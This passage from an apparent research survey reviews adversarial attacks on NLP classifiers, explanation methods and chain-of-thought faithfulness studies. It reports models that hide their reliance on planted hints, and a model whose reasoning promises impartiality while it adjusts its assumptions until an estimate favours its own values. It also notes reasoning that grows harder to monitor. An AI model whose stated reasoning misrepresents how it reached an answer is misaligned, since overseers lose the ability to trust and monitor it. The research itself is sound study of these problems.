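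In a news story about the Soweto township's birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95%). When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack caused wrong predictions with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

The network seems to have been so fragile because it treated typos as different words. After "local" became "loral", the words with the nearest vectors were "moral" and "coral". A classifier that reads whole words was much harder to fool. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements by similar words with the same part of speech, they fooled it on 2% of the sentences.

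An attacker without access to the gradient can still try changes and watch the model's scores. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text, favours those that score highest for the wrong label, combines pairs of them and swaps in another near-synonym. The attack fooled a recurrent classifier of film reviews 97% of the time, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one natural language inference pair, changing "runner" to "racer" turned "entailment" into "contradiction". The attack was aiming for that label, so a targeted attack doesn't always need the model's parameters.

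TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model depends on it:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

TextFooler measures a word's importance by how much the model's score for the correct label drops when the word is removed, with an extra term if the removal changes the prediction. For example, if removing "kind" lowers the score for the correct label "positive" from 0.95 to 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45. TextFooler then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. On five classification datasets, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 86–98% to 7–19%.

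### Whether the meaning survives

An adversarial example shows a weakness in a model only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, but many people would also read the new phrase as negative.

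Replacement methods go wrong in several ways. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, points out that methods using the dictionary WordNet ignore differences in word sense, so they might replace the lawyer's "letters" with "characters". Similar word vectors don't guarantee similar meanings either, and the minimum similarity required matters. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, but two later re-examinations list it as 0.5.

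One of those is by Morris and colleagues. In the other, *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had crowd workers judge single replacements from four attacks. These two studies and a smaller check in *Double Perturbation* (2021) used different questions, which is why their results appear to conflict.

| Study | Question to the judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Is the altered review positive or negative? | 92.3% of answers matched the original label |
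| *Double Perturbation* | What is the sentiment before and after a substitution? | Unchanged for 85% of original examples and 71% of "vulnerable" ones |
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? (1 to 5) | 3.28 for TextFooler, 2.70 for the genetic attack |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does this change preserve the meaning of the fragment? (1 to 7) | 3.47 for TextFooler, 1.85 to 2.70 for the other three |

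A review can lose some of its meaning but keep its sentiment. A sentiment classifier only has to identify the sentiment, so the low scores for meaning don't by themselves justify its errors.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) vⁱ

p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of replacements that people accept. For TextFooler, v was about 0.24, so an attack with three replacements has a 0.24³ = 1.4% chance of being valid. They consider the estimate generous, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together. But it also assumes that good replacements are spread evenly. If half of the texts had a v of 0.48 and the rest had 0, the average would still be 0.24, but 5.5% of three-word attacks would be valid. The 96%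 is therefore less certain than it looks, and it concerns meaning, which is a stricter test than the label.

Stricter attacks give a better idea of how fragile BERT was. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Judges then agreed on average that the attacks preserved the meaning, but the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some trivial changes still fooled BERT. It rated a review that began "Skip the film" as negative, but rated it as positive when "film" became "films".

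Hauser and colleagues also trained BERT on texts with random replacements, then classified each input by a vote over BERT's predictions for eight randomly altered copies. On news articles, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 4%, while accuracy on unattacked articles fell by less than a percentage point. Much of BERT's weakness seems to have come from unfamiliar wording that modest extra training could cover.

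### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem of preserving meaning by leaving the original text alone and adding a sentence to the end. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, works as follows:

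1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the real answer, then use whichever remaining version hurts the model most.

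AddSent lowered the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75.4 to 36.4 across sixteen published models. A second method, AddOneSent, picks one of the approved sentences at random without querying the model, and it lowered the average to 46.6. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 with AddSent and 89.2 with AddOneSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect on people because it takes the worst result from up to five versions of each item, and someone is likely to make a mistake on one of them.

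In 96.6% of their errors, the four main models took their answer from the added sentence. They withstood the attack better when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that the models failed to detect changes that mattered. Image classifiers have the reverse problem, oversensitivity to changes that don't matter. A synonym attack tests for oversensitivity, so a model could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

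Retraining one model on AddSent sentences raised its AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, much as BERT learned a new shortcut from the extra HANS-like examples.

### Old failures cited as current

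All sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested were older than BERT. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found that researchers kept citing the results as if they applied to newer systems. A prize-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, for example, cited them to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman collected later scores on the same test, and Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) added more in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*.

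| Model | Year | Original questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, the best of the sixteen on the original questions | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| Best result in Gupta and colleagues | 2023 or earlier | 94 | 84 | 85 |

AddSent exposed a real weakness, but one mostly limited to the models of 2017. The performance drop it caused later shrank from 42 points to 10.

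Bowman also sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Readers of the literature therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Surveys make this worse because they collect studies that are already out of date and then remain in use for years. For example, the attacks by Ebrahimi and by Alzantot that Belinkov and Glass describe targeted networks without BERT's kind of pretraining. Belinkov and Glass's section on adversarial examples is still a good guide to methods, but it is a poor guide to what newer models get wrong.

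### Testing the attacks

Gupta and colleagues tested more than 20 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, to see which of the old problems remained. Some had gone, since in 14 common pairings of training and test data, at least one model was over 90% accurate and lost no more than 3 points on the unfamiliar test set. But on HANS, the best models scored 98.9% on the word-overlap items and only about 70% on the other two kinds. Models also still failed many CheckList tests and were inconsistent on contrast sets.

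Gupta and colleagues were most critical of adversarial evaluation itself. The usual success rate counts every changed prediction, but they counted one only if the correct label stayed the same and a detector, a BERT model trained to recognise TextFooler's edits, failed to flag the text. Under these criteria, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on natural language inference fell from 94.9% to 6%.

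That drop combines attacks that changed the correct label with attacks that the detector caught. On the inference task, TextFooler changed the correct label in roughly 40% of cases, averaged over the models. If the rate for GPT-2 XL was similar, the attack still fooled it without changing the correct label in at least 55% of cases, and the detector caught most of those. A detector makes the whole system safer, but it doesn't make GPT-2 XL itself more robust. The 40% figure is uncertain because GPT-4 judged the labels, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%, on only 100 examples per dataset. The study is strong evidence that published success rates were too high, but weaker evidence that the models were robust.

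By Bowman's standard, these results are also out of date. The study's newest models date from 2023, and Gupta and colleagues left out the largest models available then, so their scores can't show how sensitive today's models are to small changes in wording.

### Where challenge sets end

Some studies could fit under either challenge sets or adversarial examples. Belinkov and Glass classify Jia and Liang's work as adversarial, while Gupta and colleagues list its AddSent and AddOneSent datasets among their challenge sets. Belinkov and Glass also place a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk under adversarial examples, although it added typos to text without searching for the ones that would lower a particular model's performance.

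| Items | Correct answer after the change | Chosen by testing a model | Theme in the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues' word swaps | May change | No | Challenge sets |
| Belinkov and Bisk's typos | Should stay the same | No | Adversarial examples |
| AddOneSent | Stays the same | No | Adversarial examples |
| AddSent | Stays the same | Yes | Adversarial examples |
| HotFlip's character swaps | Should stay the same | Yes | Adversarial examples |

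The survey's classifications fit a rule about whether the correct answer changes. A more useful distinction is whether someone chose the items by testing a model, because this affects what a score means. A score on a fixed set measures how often a model fails on those items and can be compared with other models' scores. A search shows that a failure exists near a given input, and a longer search will find more failures. Bowman describes an extreme case in which people write test items and keep only those that a particular model gets wrong, so that model scores zero however good it is.

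Jia and Liang's other method, AddAny, mostly found peculiarities of one model. It searches for ten words of gibberish that make a particular model answer incorrectly. Gibberish chosen against a model called BiDAF cut that model's F1 score to 4.8, but three other models still scored between 46 and 61 on it. AddSent found a weakness the models shared, since all four scored between 32 and 38 on sentences chosen against BiDAF.

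## Explaining predictions: local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

An adversarial search can reveal that changing one word reverses a classifier's answer, but not how the classifier reached the original answer. Explanation methods are meant to show this. Danilevsky and colleagues sorted them along two axes taken from surveys of explainable AI in general. The first is whether a method explains a single prediction (local) or the model's predictive process as a whole (global). The second is whether it uses information the model produces while making the prediction (self-explaining) or needs an additional operation afterwards (post-hoc).

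The table applies the four combinations to a classifier that labels "The letters were not bad" as positive or negative. Each cell also gives the number of the survey's 50 papers in that category.

| | Post-hoc | Self-explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Local | LIME's score for each word in the sentence (11) | The words the classifier selected before deciding, or its attention weights (35) |
| Global | A decision tree trained to copy the classifier's answers (3) | A classifier that consists of readable rules (1) |

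### Four explanations of "not bad"

For text, LIME's altered copies are the sentence with random words removed, and the simple model it fits to their scores is linear:

min Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₀ + Σ w_i z_i

z is a shortened copy, and z_i is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it isn't. f(z) is the classifier's score, g(z) is the linear model's estimate of it, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The weights w_i are the explanation.

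Suppose that only "not" and "bad" affect the classifier. Its positive score is 0.8 with both words, 0.1 with only "bad", 0.4 with only "not" and 0.5 with neither. If all four versions of the sentence count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0, because "bad" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. Yet deleting "bad" from the original sentence, which has both words, lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4 and changes the prediction from positive to negative.

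*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem raised by Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME. A word's score in one sentence doesn't carry over to others. For example, "not" contributes to a negative prediction in "not good" but not in "not bad". Ribeiro and colleagues' later method looks for a set of words that usually keeps the prediction the same when random words of the same part of speech replace the rest.

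To pick out a rationale, Lei and colleagues' 2016 method uses two networks. One, the selector, marks each word as in or out, and the other predicts the sentiment from the marked words alone. Training minimizes

prediction error + λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_(t−1)|

where m_t is 1 if word t is in and 0 if it is out. The λ₁ term charges for every selected word, and the λ₂ term charges for every switch between in and out, so the selector prefers short, unbroken phrases such as "not bad".

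The user then knows that no other words reached the predictor. But the selector read the whole sentence, and its choice is unexplained. In principle, it could pass on "the" for positive texts and "were" for negative ones, and the predictor would learn this code. Luo and colleagues describe a safeguard from 2019, in which a third network is trained to predict the sentiment from the rejected words. The selector is trained to make this network fail, so it can't leave the informative words behind.

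To build a global surrogate, a researcher runs the classifier on thousands of reviews and trains a decision tree on its predictions. One branch of the tree might label a review negative if it contains "bad" without "not". Danilevsky and colleagues warn that a surrogate and the original model may use completely different mechanisms even when their predictions agree. A classifier made only of rules avoids this problem because its rules, such as reversing the value of any opinion word after "not", are the computation itself. The only paper in the global self-explaining cell, by Pröllochs and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to find negation rules.

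### Why so few papers were global

The survey's scope partly explains why only four papers were global. In their conclusion, however, Danilevsky and colleagues look for the cause in the field. Rules and decision trees are so clearly explainable that researchers rarely advertise them as explainable, and they suggest that neglecting these methods may be an oversight.

Their title search would probably have missed many such models anyway, since someone who thinks a rule set is obviously clear has little reason to put "interpretability" in a title. Their case for studying such models holds whatever the count, because researchers know the real reason for every prediction a rule set makes and can check whether a method like LIME finds it.

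### Methods that fit more than one cell

The boundary between post-hoc and self-explaining methods is less clear than the table suggests. Gradient saliency takes a backward pass through the network after the prediction, which makes it post-hoc by the survey's definition. But the survey lists both gradient saliency and input perturbation, the operation behind LIME, in both columns. This may be because, as the survey remarks elsewhere, a single network often supplies both the prediction and the material for its explanation.

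Attention counts as self-explaining because the model computes the weights before it makes the prediction, although researchers disputed whether the weights explain the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) cite attention as a warning that the claim that a method is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

"Global" is also ambiguous. In the neuron survey by Sajjad and colleagues, it describes a result that holds over a whole corpus. A list of neurons that respond to plural nouns is global in this sense, although it explains very little about how the model makes predictions.

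Probing fits the distinction between local and global explanations so poorly that two surveys from 2021 classify it differently. Luo and colleagues cover only local methods and include probing as one of three main types. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists it under global explanations. The global label makes more sense, because a probing score summarizes many examples and doesn't explain why the model gave one particular answer. Luo and colleagues wanted to serve users without expertise in machine learning, but they concede that probing is for researchers.

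Madsen and colleagues classify methods by the form of the explanation and by the information needed to produce it, from the model's outputs alone to all of its weights. In one of their examples, a classifier wrongly labels the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive. An explanation could highlight words, show what small change would break the prediction, name the training reviews that influenced it, construct an opposite example, or give a reason in a sentence. All five forms are local. Because a small change that breaks a prediction counts as an explanation, they include HotFlip, which other surveys treat as an attack.

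Madsen and colleagues also add a level between local and global for explanations of a whole output class, such as how much a film's genre matters to the label "positive". Their scheme is more helpful than the two axes for choosing a method, because it specifies what the user will see and what access the method requires. They expect that more abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely.

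### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it is dangerous to mistake a plausible explanation, which convinces people, for a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people do their work. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For the same reason, they reject human ratings and human-written reference explanations as tests of faithfulness.

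This makes the evaluation record in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey look worse. Besides the 32 papers that inspected explanations only informally or did not evaluate them, 12 compared explanations with reference data and nine asked people to evaluate them; some did both. Many of these more careful evaluations probably measured plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, which they report without endorsing:

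| Assumption | An explanation method fails if ... |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | it explains two such models differently |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar | it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs |
| Some words matter more than others, and each contributes independently | erasing the words it ranks highest leaves the decision unchanged |

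All three assumptions can be wrong. A surrogate tree can give the same answers as a classifier for different reasons, and the words in "not bad" don't contribute independently to a prediction. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a long enough search will find a case where the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, rather than ask whether it is faithful in general.

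Danilevsky and colleagues classify explanations by how much of the model's behaviour they cover (local or global) and when they arise (post-hoc or self-explaining). Neither axis measures faithfulness, so an explanation's place in the classification guarantees that it is faithful only if the model is fully transparent, such as a pure rule set. The survey ends by calling for harder questions about faithfulness.

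### Models that write out their reasoning

Researchers were already studying explanations written in ordinary sentences when these surveys appeared. Luo and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Camburu and colleagues that wrote an explanation first and then used it to predict whether one sentence followed from another. Camburu's team later showed that the system's explanations could contradict its predictions.

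Many large language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This explanation is local and self-explaining, while a justification that a user requests after the answer is post-hoc. But a model may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes the first step, so writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

The most common test is to add a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the suggested answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from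 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had little relation to its acknowledgement rate.

By a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one choice among four, so there was little reason for the answers to include an explanation.

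An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had reported an acknowledgment rate of 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1, against 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judging differed too. The effect of judging alone is large, as Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found by scoring the same cases again:

| Hint | Keywords, then three AI judges (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
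|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose it before | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| The question's metadata contains it | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All five | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The keyword stage accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models by the first method and seventh by the other. A single published faithfulness rate therefore means little unless readers know how it was measured.

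In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning can omit a hint because it is incomplete, without being unfaithful. They tested mainly small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they substituted three dots for reasoning that omitted the hint, the answer often changed, so the reasoning had influenced it. Influence is a weaker property than faithfulness, since misleading reasoning can also influence an answer.

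They also sampled many chains of thought per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters). But users normally see only one attempt, and a 13% chance of a mention per attempt would be enough to produce at least one mention in 16 attempts 89% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped for hints in metadata or visual markers.

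### Tests without planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) put ordinary yes-or-no questions to models in both directions. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It often answered no to the reverse question too, but the stated reason was then that such a comparison makes no sense between continents.

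Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 points between the two questions and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question. By this measure, 13% of 4,834 pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. They call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, although the reasoning text comes before the answer. They acknowledge that the wording might instead change which facts a model recalls. Probes could partly decode the bias before the reasoning began, which fits their explanation but doesn't show that the model used the decoded information.

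A different approach is to ask whether explanations help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compare this with LIME, whose linear model also stands in for a complicated one on nearby inputs. They gave a predictor model another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked how that model would answer about a slightly different patient. The predictor tried with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

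NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG (normalized simulatability gain) is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

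This is the best evidence that written explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. It comes from narrow choices between two options, mostly about people described by a few attributes, so the percentages may not hold for long tasks.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts. Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' outputs usually contained both the relevant feature and the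 behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The team also found unfaithful chains of thought when they applied the procedure to reasoning models.

A chain of thought can include a promise of fairness that the model doesn't keep. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an estimate, and a result on one side of a threshold suited its values better. Its raw reasoning almost always stated an intention to be unbiased, but the model often calculated a figure on the less favorable side and then revised its assumptions until the result crossed the threshold. A reader could still notice these revisions, so an unfaithful chain of thought can be useful for monitoring.

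That use depends on the model reasoning in writing. Danilevsky and colleagues noted in 2020 that many explanations cover only part of the path from input to output. For example, a system that lists the arithmetic steps for a word problem may not explain how it derived those steps from the text. The same limit now applies to chains of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI reported its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and could do many more tasks without one.

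Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for developers to publish, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. As of mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five, though at least one of them had reported each indicator. Most of the published results came from the companies' private evaluations, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

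## What the surveys left out

The five surveys excluded some work on purpose, noted some gaps that nobody had filled yet, and missed some research published outside the venues they covered. Later reviews have counted enough studies to show how large several of these gaps were.

### Interventions without probes

In a footnote, Belinkov sets aside studies that intervene in a model without using a probing classifier. He names three and co-wrote two of them, including Bau and colleagues' study of translation neurons.

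One excluded method is causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took from research on cause and effect in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. The drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a neural network, the mediator can be a neuron or an attention head.

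Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it:

1. Give the model "The nurse said that" and compare the probabilities of "he" (3.1%) and "she" (22.4%). Their ratio, y, is 0.14.
2. Change "nurse" to "man". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rises to 13.1. This relative change is the total effect.
3. Run the sentence with "man", but hold one neuron at the value it had for "nurse". The change in y is now the direct effect, which doesn't pass through that neuron.
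4. Run the sentence with "nurse", but give the neuron the value it had for "man". The change in y is the indirect effect.

With z for the neuron's value,

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. If copying the neuron's value in step 4 doubled y from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over 2,873 sentences made from 17 templates and 169 professions.

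To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she ___", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer), and copied in attention weights from a version with "he". In the small GPT-2, changing ten heads had as large an effect as changing all 144. Many heads reduce the effect and partly cancel the rest, so the other 134 are not necessarily inactive. The main results leave out 73 of the 160 sentences because swapping the pronoun had a negative or small effect in them. Including them lowers the average total effect from 0.25 to 0.12.

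Vig and colleagues found that changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. When they changed neurons one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them all together. They conclude that neurons amplify each other. Part of the gap may arise because ratios multiply. If 100 independent neurons each raised y by 5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be about 130. Vig and colleagues report, though, that their results held up under other measures.

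Mediation analysis doesn't use a probe, so it avoids the problem of probes relying on the wrong features. But it needs pairs of inputs that differ in the property under study, and good pairs are hard to find. For example, changing "nurse" to "man" changes the gender but also removes the profession. The results also may not carry over to other models. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the method to models retrained to reduce bias and found that the layers containing the most important heads varied between models.

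### English and BERT

Belinkov and Glass wrote in 2019 that much of the analysis work focused on English. Belinkov later added that researchers could rarely compare architectures fairly because the models were trained on different data. Ideally, they would train several architectures on the same data, or one architecture on several datasets. One study he cited took the second approach and found that models need less data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode common sense.

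Two reviews show how uneven the coverage was. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 probing studies, covering 289 tasks and 161 models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, up to July 2025.

| Coverage | Share | Review |
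|---|---|---|
| Articles that tested only English | 69% | Graichen and colleagues |
| Articles that tested English, alone or with other languages | 91% | Graichen and colleagues |
| Results on BERT | 30% | Graichen and colleagues |
| Results on BERT and its variants | 58% | Graichen and colleagues |
| Studies comparing BERT-like models with left-to-right ones | 13% | Graichen and colleagues |
| Probing tasks tried on BERT | 72% | Waldis and colleagues |
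| Probing tasks tried on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT | 42% | Waldis and colleagues |
| Models tested on parts of speech, the most common task | 23% | Waldis and colleagues |

These figures cover whole periods, so they can't show whether coverage has improved since the surveys criticized it. They show that general statements about "neural language models" in this literature often rest on studies of BERT in English. Graichen and colleagues say that an earlier systematic review, by López-Otal and colleagues in 2025, also found that research concentrated on BERT.

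Waldis and colleagues responded with a benchmark that applies the same linear probes to 59 models on 208 datasets. All the datasets are in English, so the benchmark helps compare models but doesn't address the lack of work on other languages. Encoders like BERT did better than left-to-right models, and even left-to-right models with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than an encoder with 110 million.

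This still isn't the experiment Belinkov wanted, because the models had different training data. The probes also used only the last layer. BERT's vector for "letters" can contain information about the words that follow, which a left-to-right model's can't, so the comparison partly measures how much of the sentence each model had access to. Graichen and colleagues also found an advantage for BERT-like models on BLiMP's minimal pairs when they compared models of similar size or with similar amounts of training data. But in the studies they reviewed, all the models above a billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens were left-to-right.

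### From components to circuits

The surveys' categories mostly concern one part of a model at a time, or its answers as a whole. Circuit analysis asks how several parts work together to produce an answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, define a circuit as a group of components that closely reproduces the full model's performance on a narrow task. For the choice between "was" and "were" in "The letters from the lawyer were kind", the methods ask different questions:

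| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Probing | Can a classifier read "plural" from the model's state before the verb? |
| Attention heatmap | Which head links the verb to "letters"? |
| Challenge set | Does the model prefer "were" to "was"? |
| Ablation | Does it still prefer "were" with certain neurons switched off? |
| Mediation analysis | If "letters" becomes "letter", how much of the effect on the verb passes through a given head? |
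| Circuit analysis | Which components carry the number from "letters" to the verb, and what does each of them do? |

The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" by continuing the pattern. An attention head in an early layer adds information to each token's vector about the token before it. At the final "A", a head in a later layer attends to a "B" that followed an earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely. Neither head could do this alone. Kovaleva and colleagues' five attention patterns describe heads one by one, so they would not capture how the two heads work together.

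Some researchers set a stricter standard, under which an explanation must trace the whole path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads explain only part of the prediction. Researchers would also have to show how the model detects that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, and how it turns the copied information into a prediction.

Most of the surveys could not have covered mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term for a series of articles about image classifiers that he and others at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. Belinkov and Glass had finished their survey more than a year before the first article, and Danilevsky and colleagues' search ended with 2019. The journal accepted Belinkov's review in September 2021, a few months before Anthropic published its first long report on circuits in Transformer language models.

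Leaving out circuits is harder to defend in the two surveys from 2021. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps from computer vision, and Belinkov mentions that others had proposed probes for vision models at about the same time. Work on circuits in image classifiers was therefore relevant, and it was already public while both surveys were in preparation. The neuron survey by Sajjad and colleagues came out in its final form in 2022. None of its five classes covers circuits, even though the first open problem it lists is that neurons work in groups.

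### Two communities

Until mid-2023, researchers in the mechanistic community mostly shared their results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. A survey based on conference papers would have missed nearly all of its work.

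Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, in turn, often neglected earlier NLP work and began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. In one such guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching, the copying of internal values between runs of a model, to a 2022 paper on editing facts. Vig and colleagues had already used the technique in 2020 (step 4 above), as had another team. In 2023 Belinkov publicly criticised a new paper for ignoring about five years of earlier work.

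"Mechanistic" now has several meanings. In the strict sense, it describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. More loosely, it can mean any study of a model's internals, anything produced by the mechanistic community, or interpretability research in general. Vig and colleagues came from NLP, but their study fits the strict sense. Most probing studies fit only the looser ones. Whether the surveys missed mechanistic interpretability therefore depends partly on the definition. They left out circuits and the mechanistic community, but they covered many of the methods that community later used.

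Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side of this history, and Wiegreffe had taken part in the dispute over whether attention counts as an explanation. A mechanistic researcher might give more weight to what was new about circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes the clash, but says the two communities shared the goal of AI safety. That goal fits the mechanistic researchers better, since much of the early NLP work studied what networks learn about grammar and meaning.

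Contact between NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers has increased since then. NLP researchers have spoken at mechanistic interpretability workshops, and many now call their own work mechanistic. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cites López-Otal and colleagues' review of linguistic studies.

### Influence on the rest of NLP

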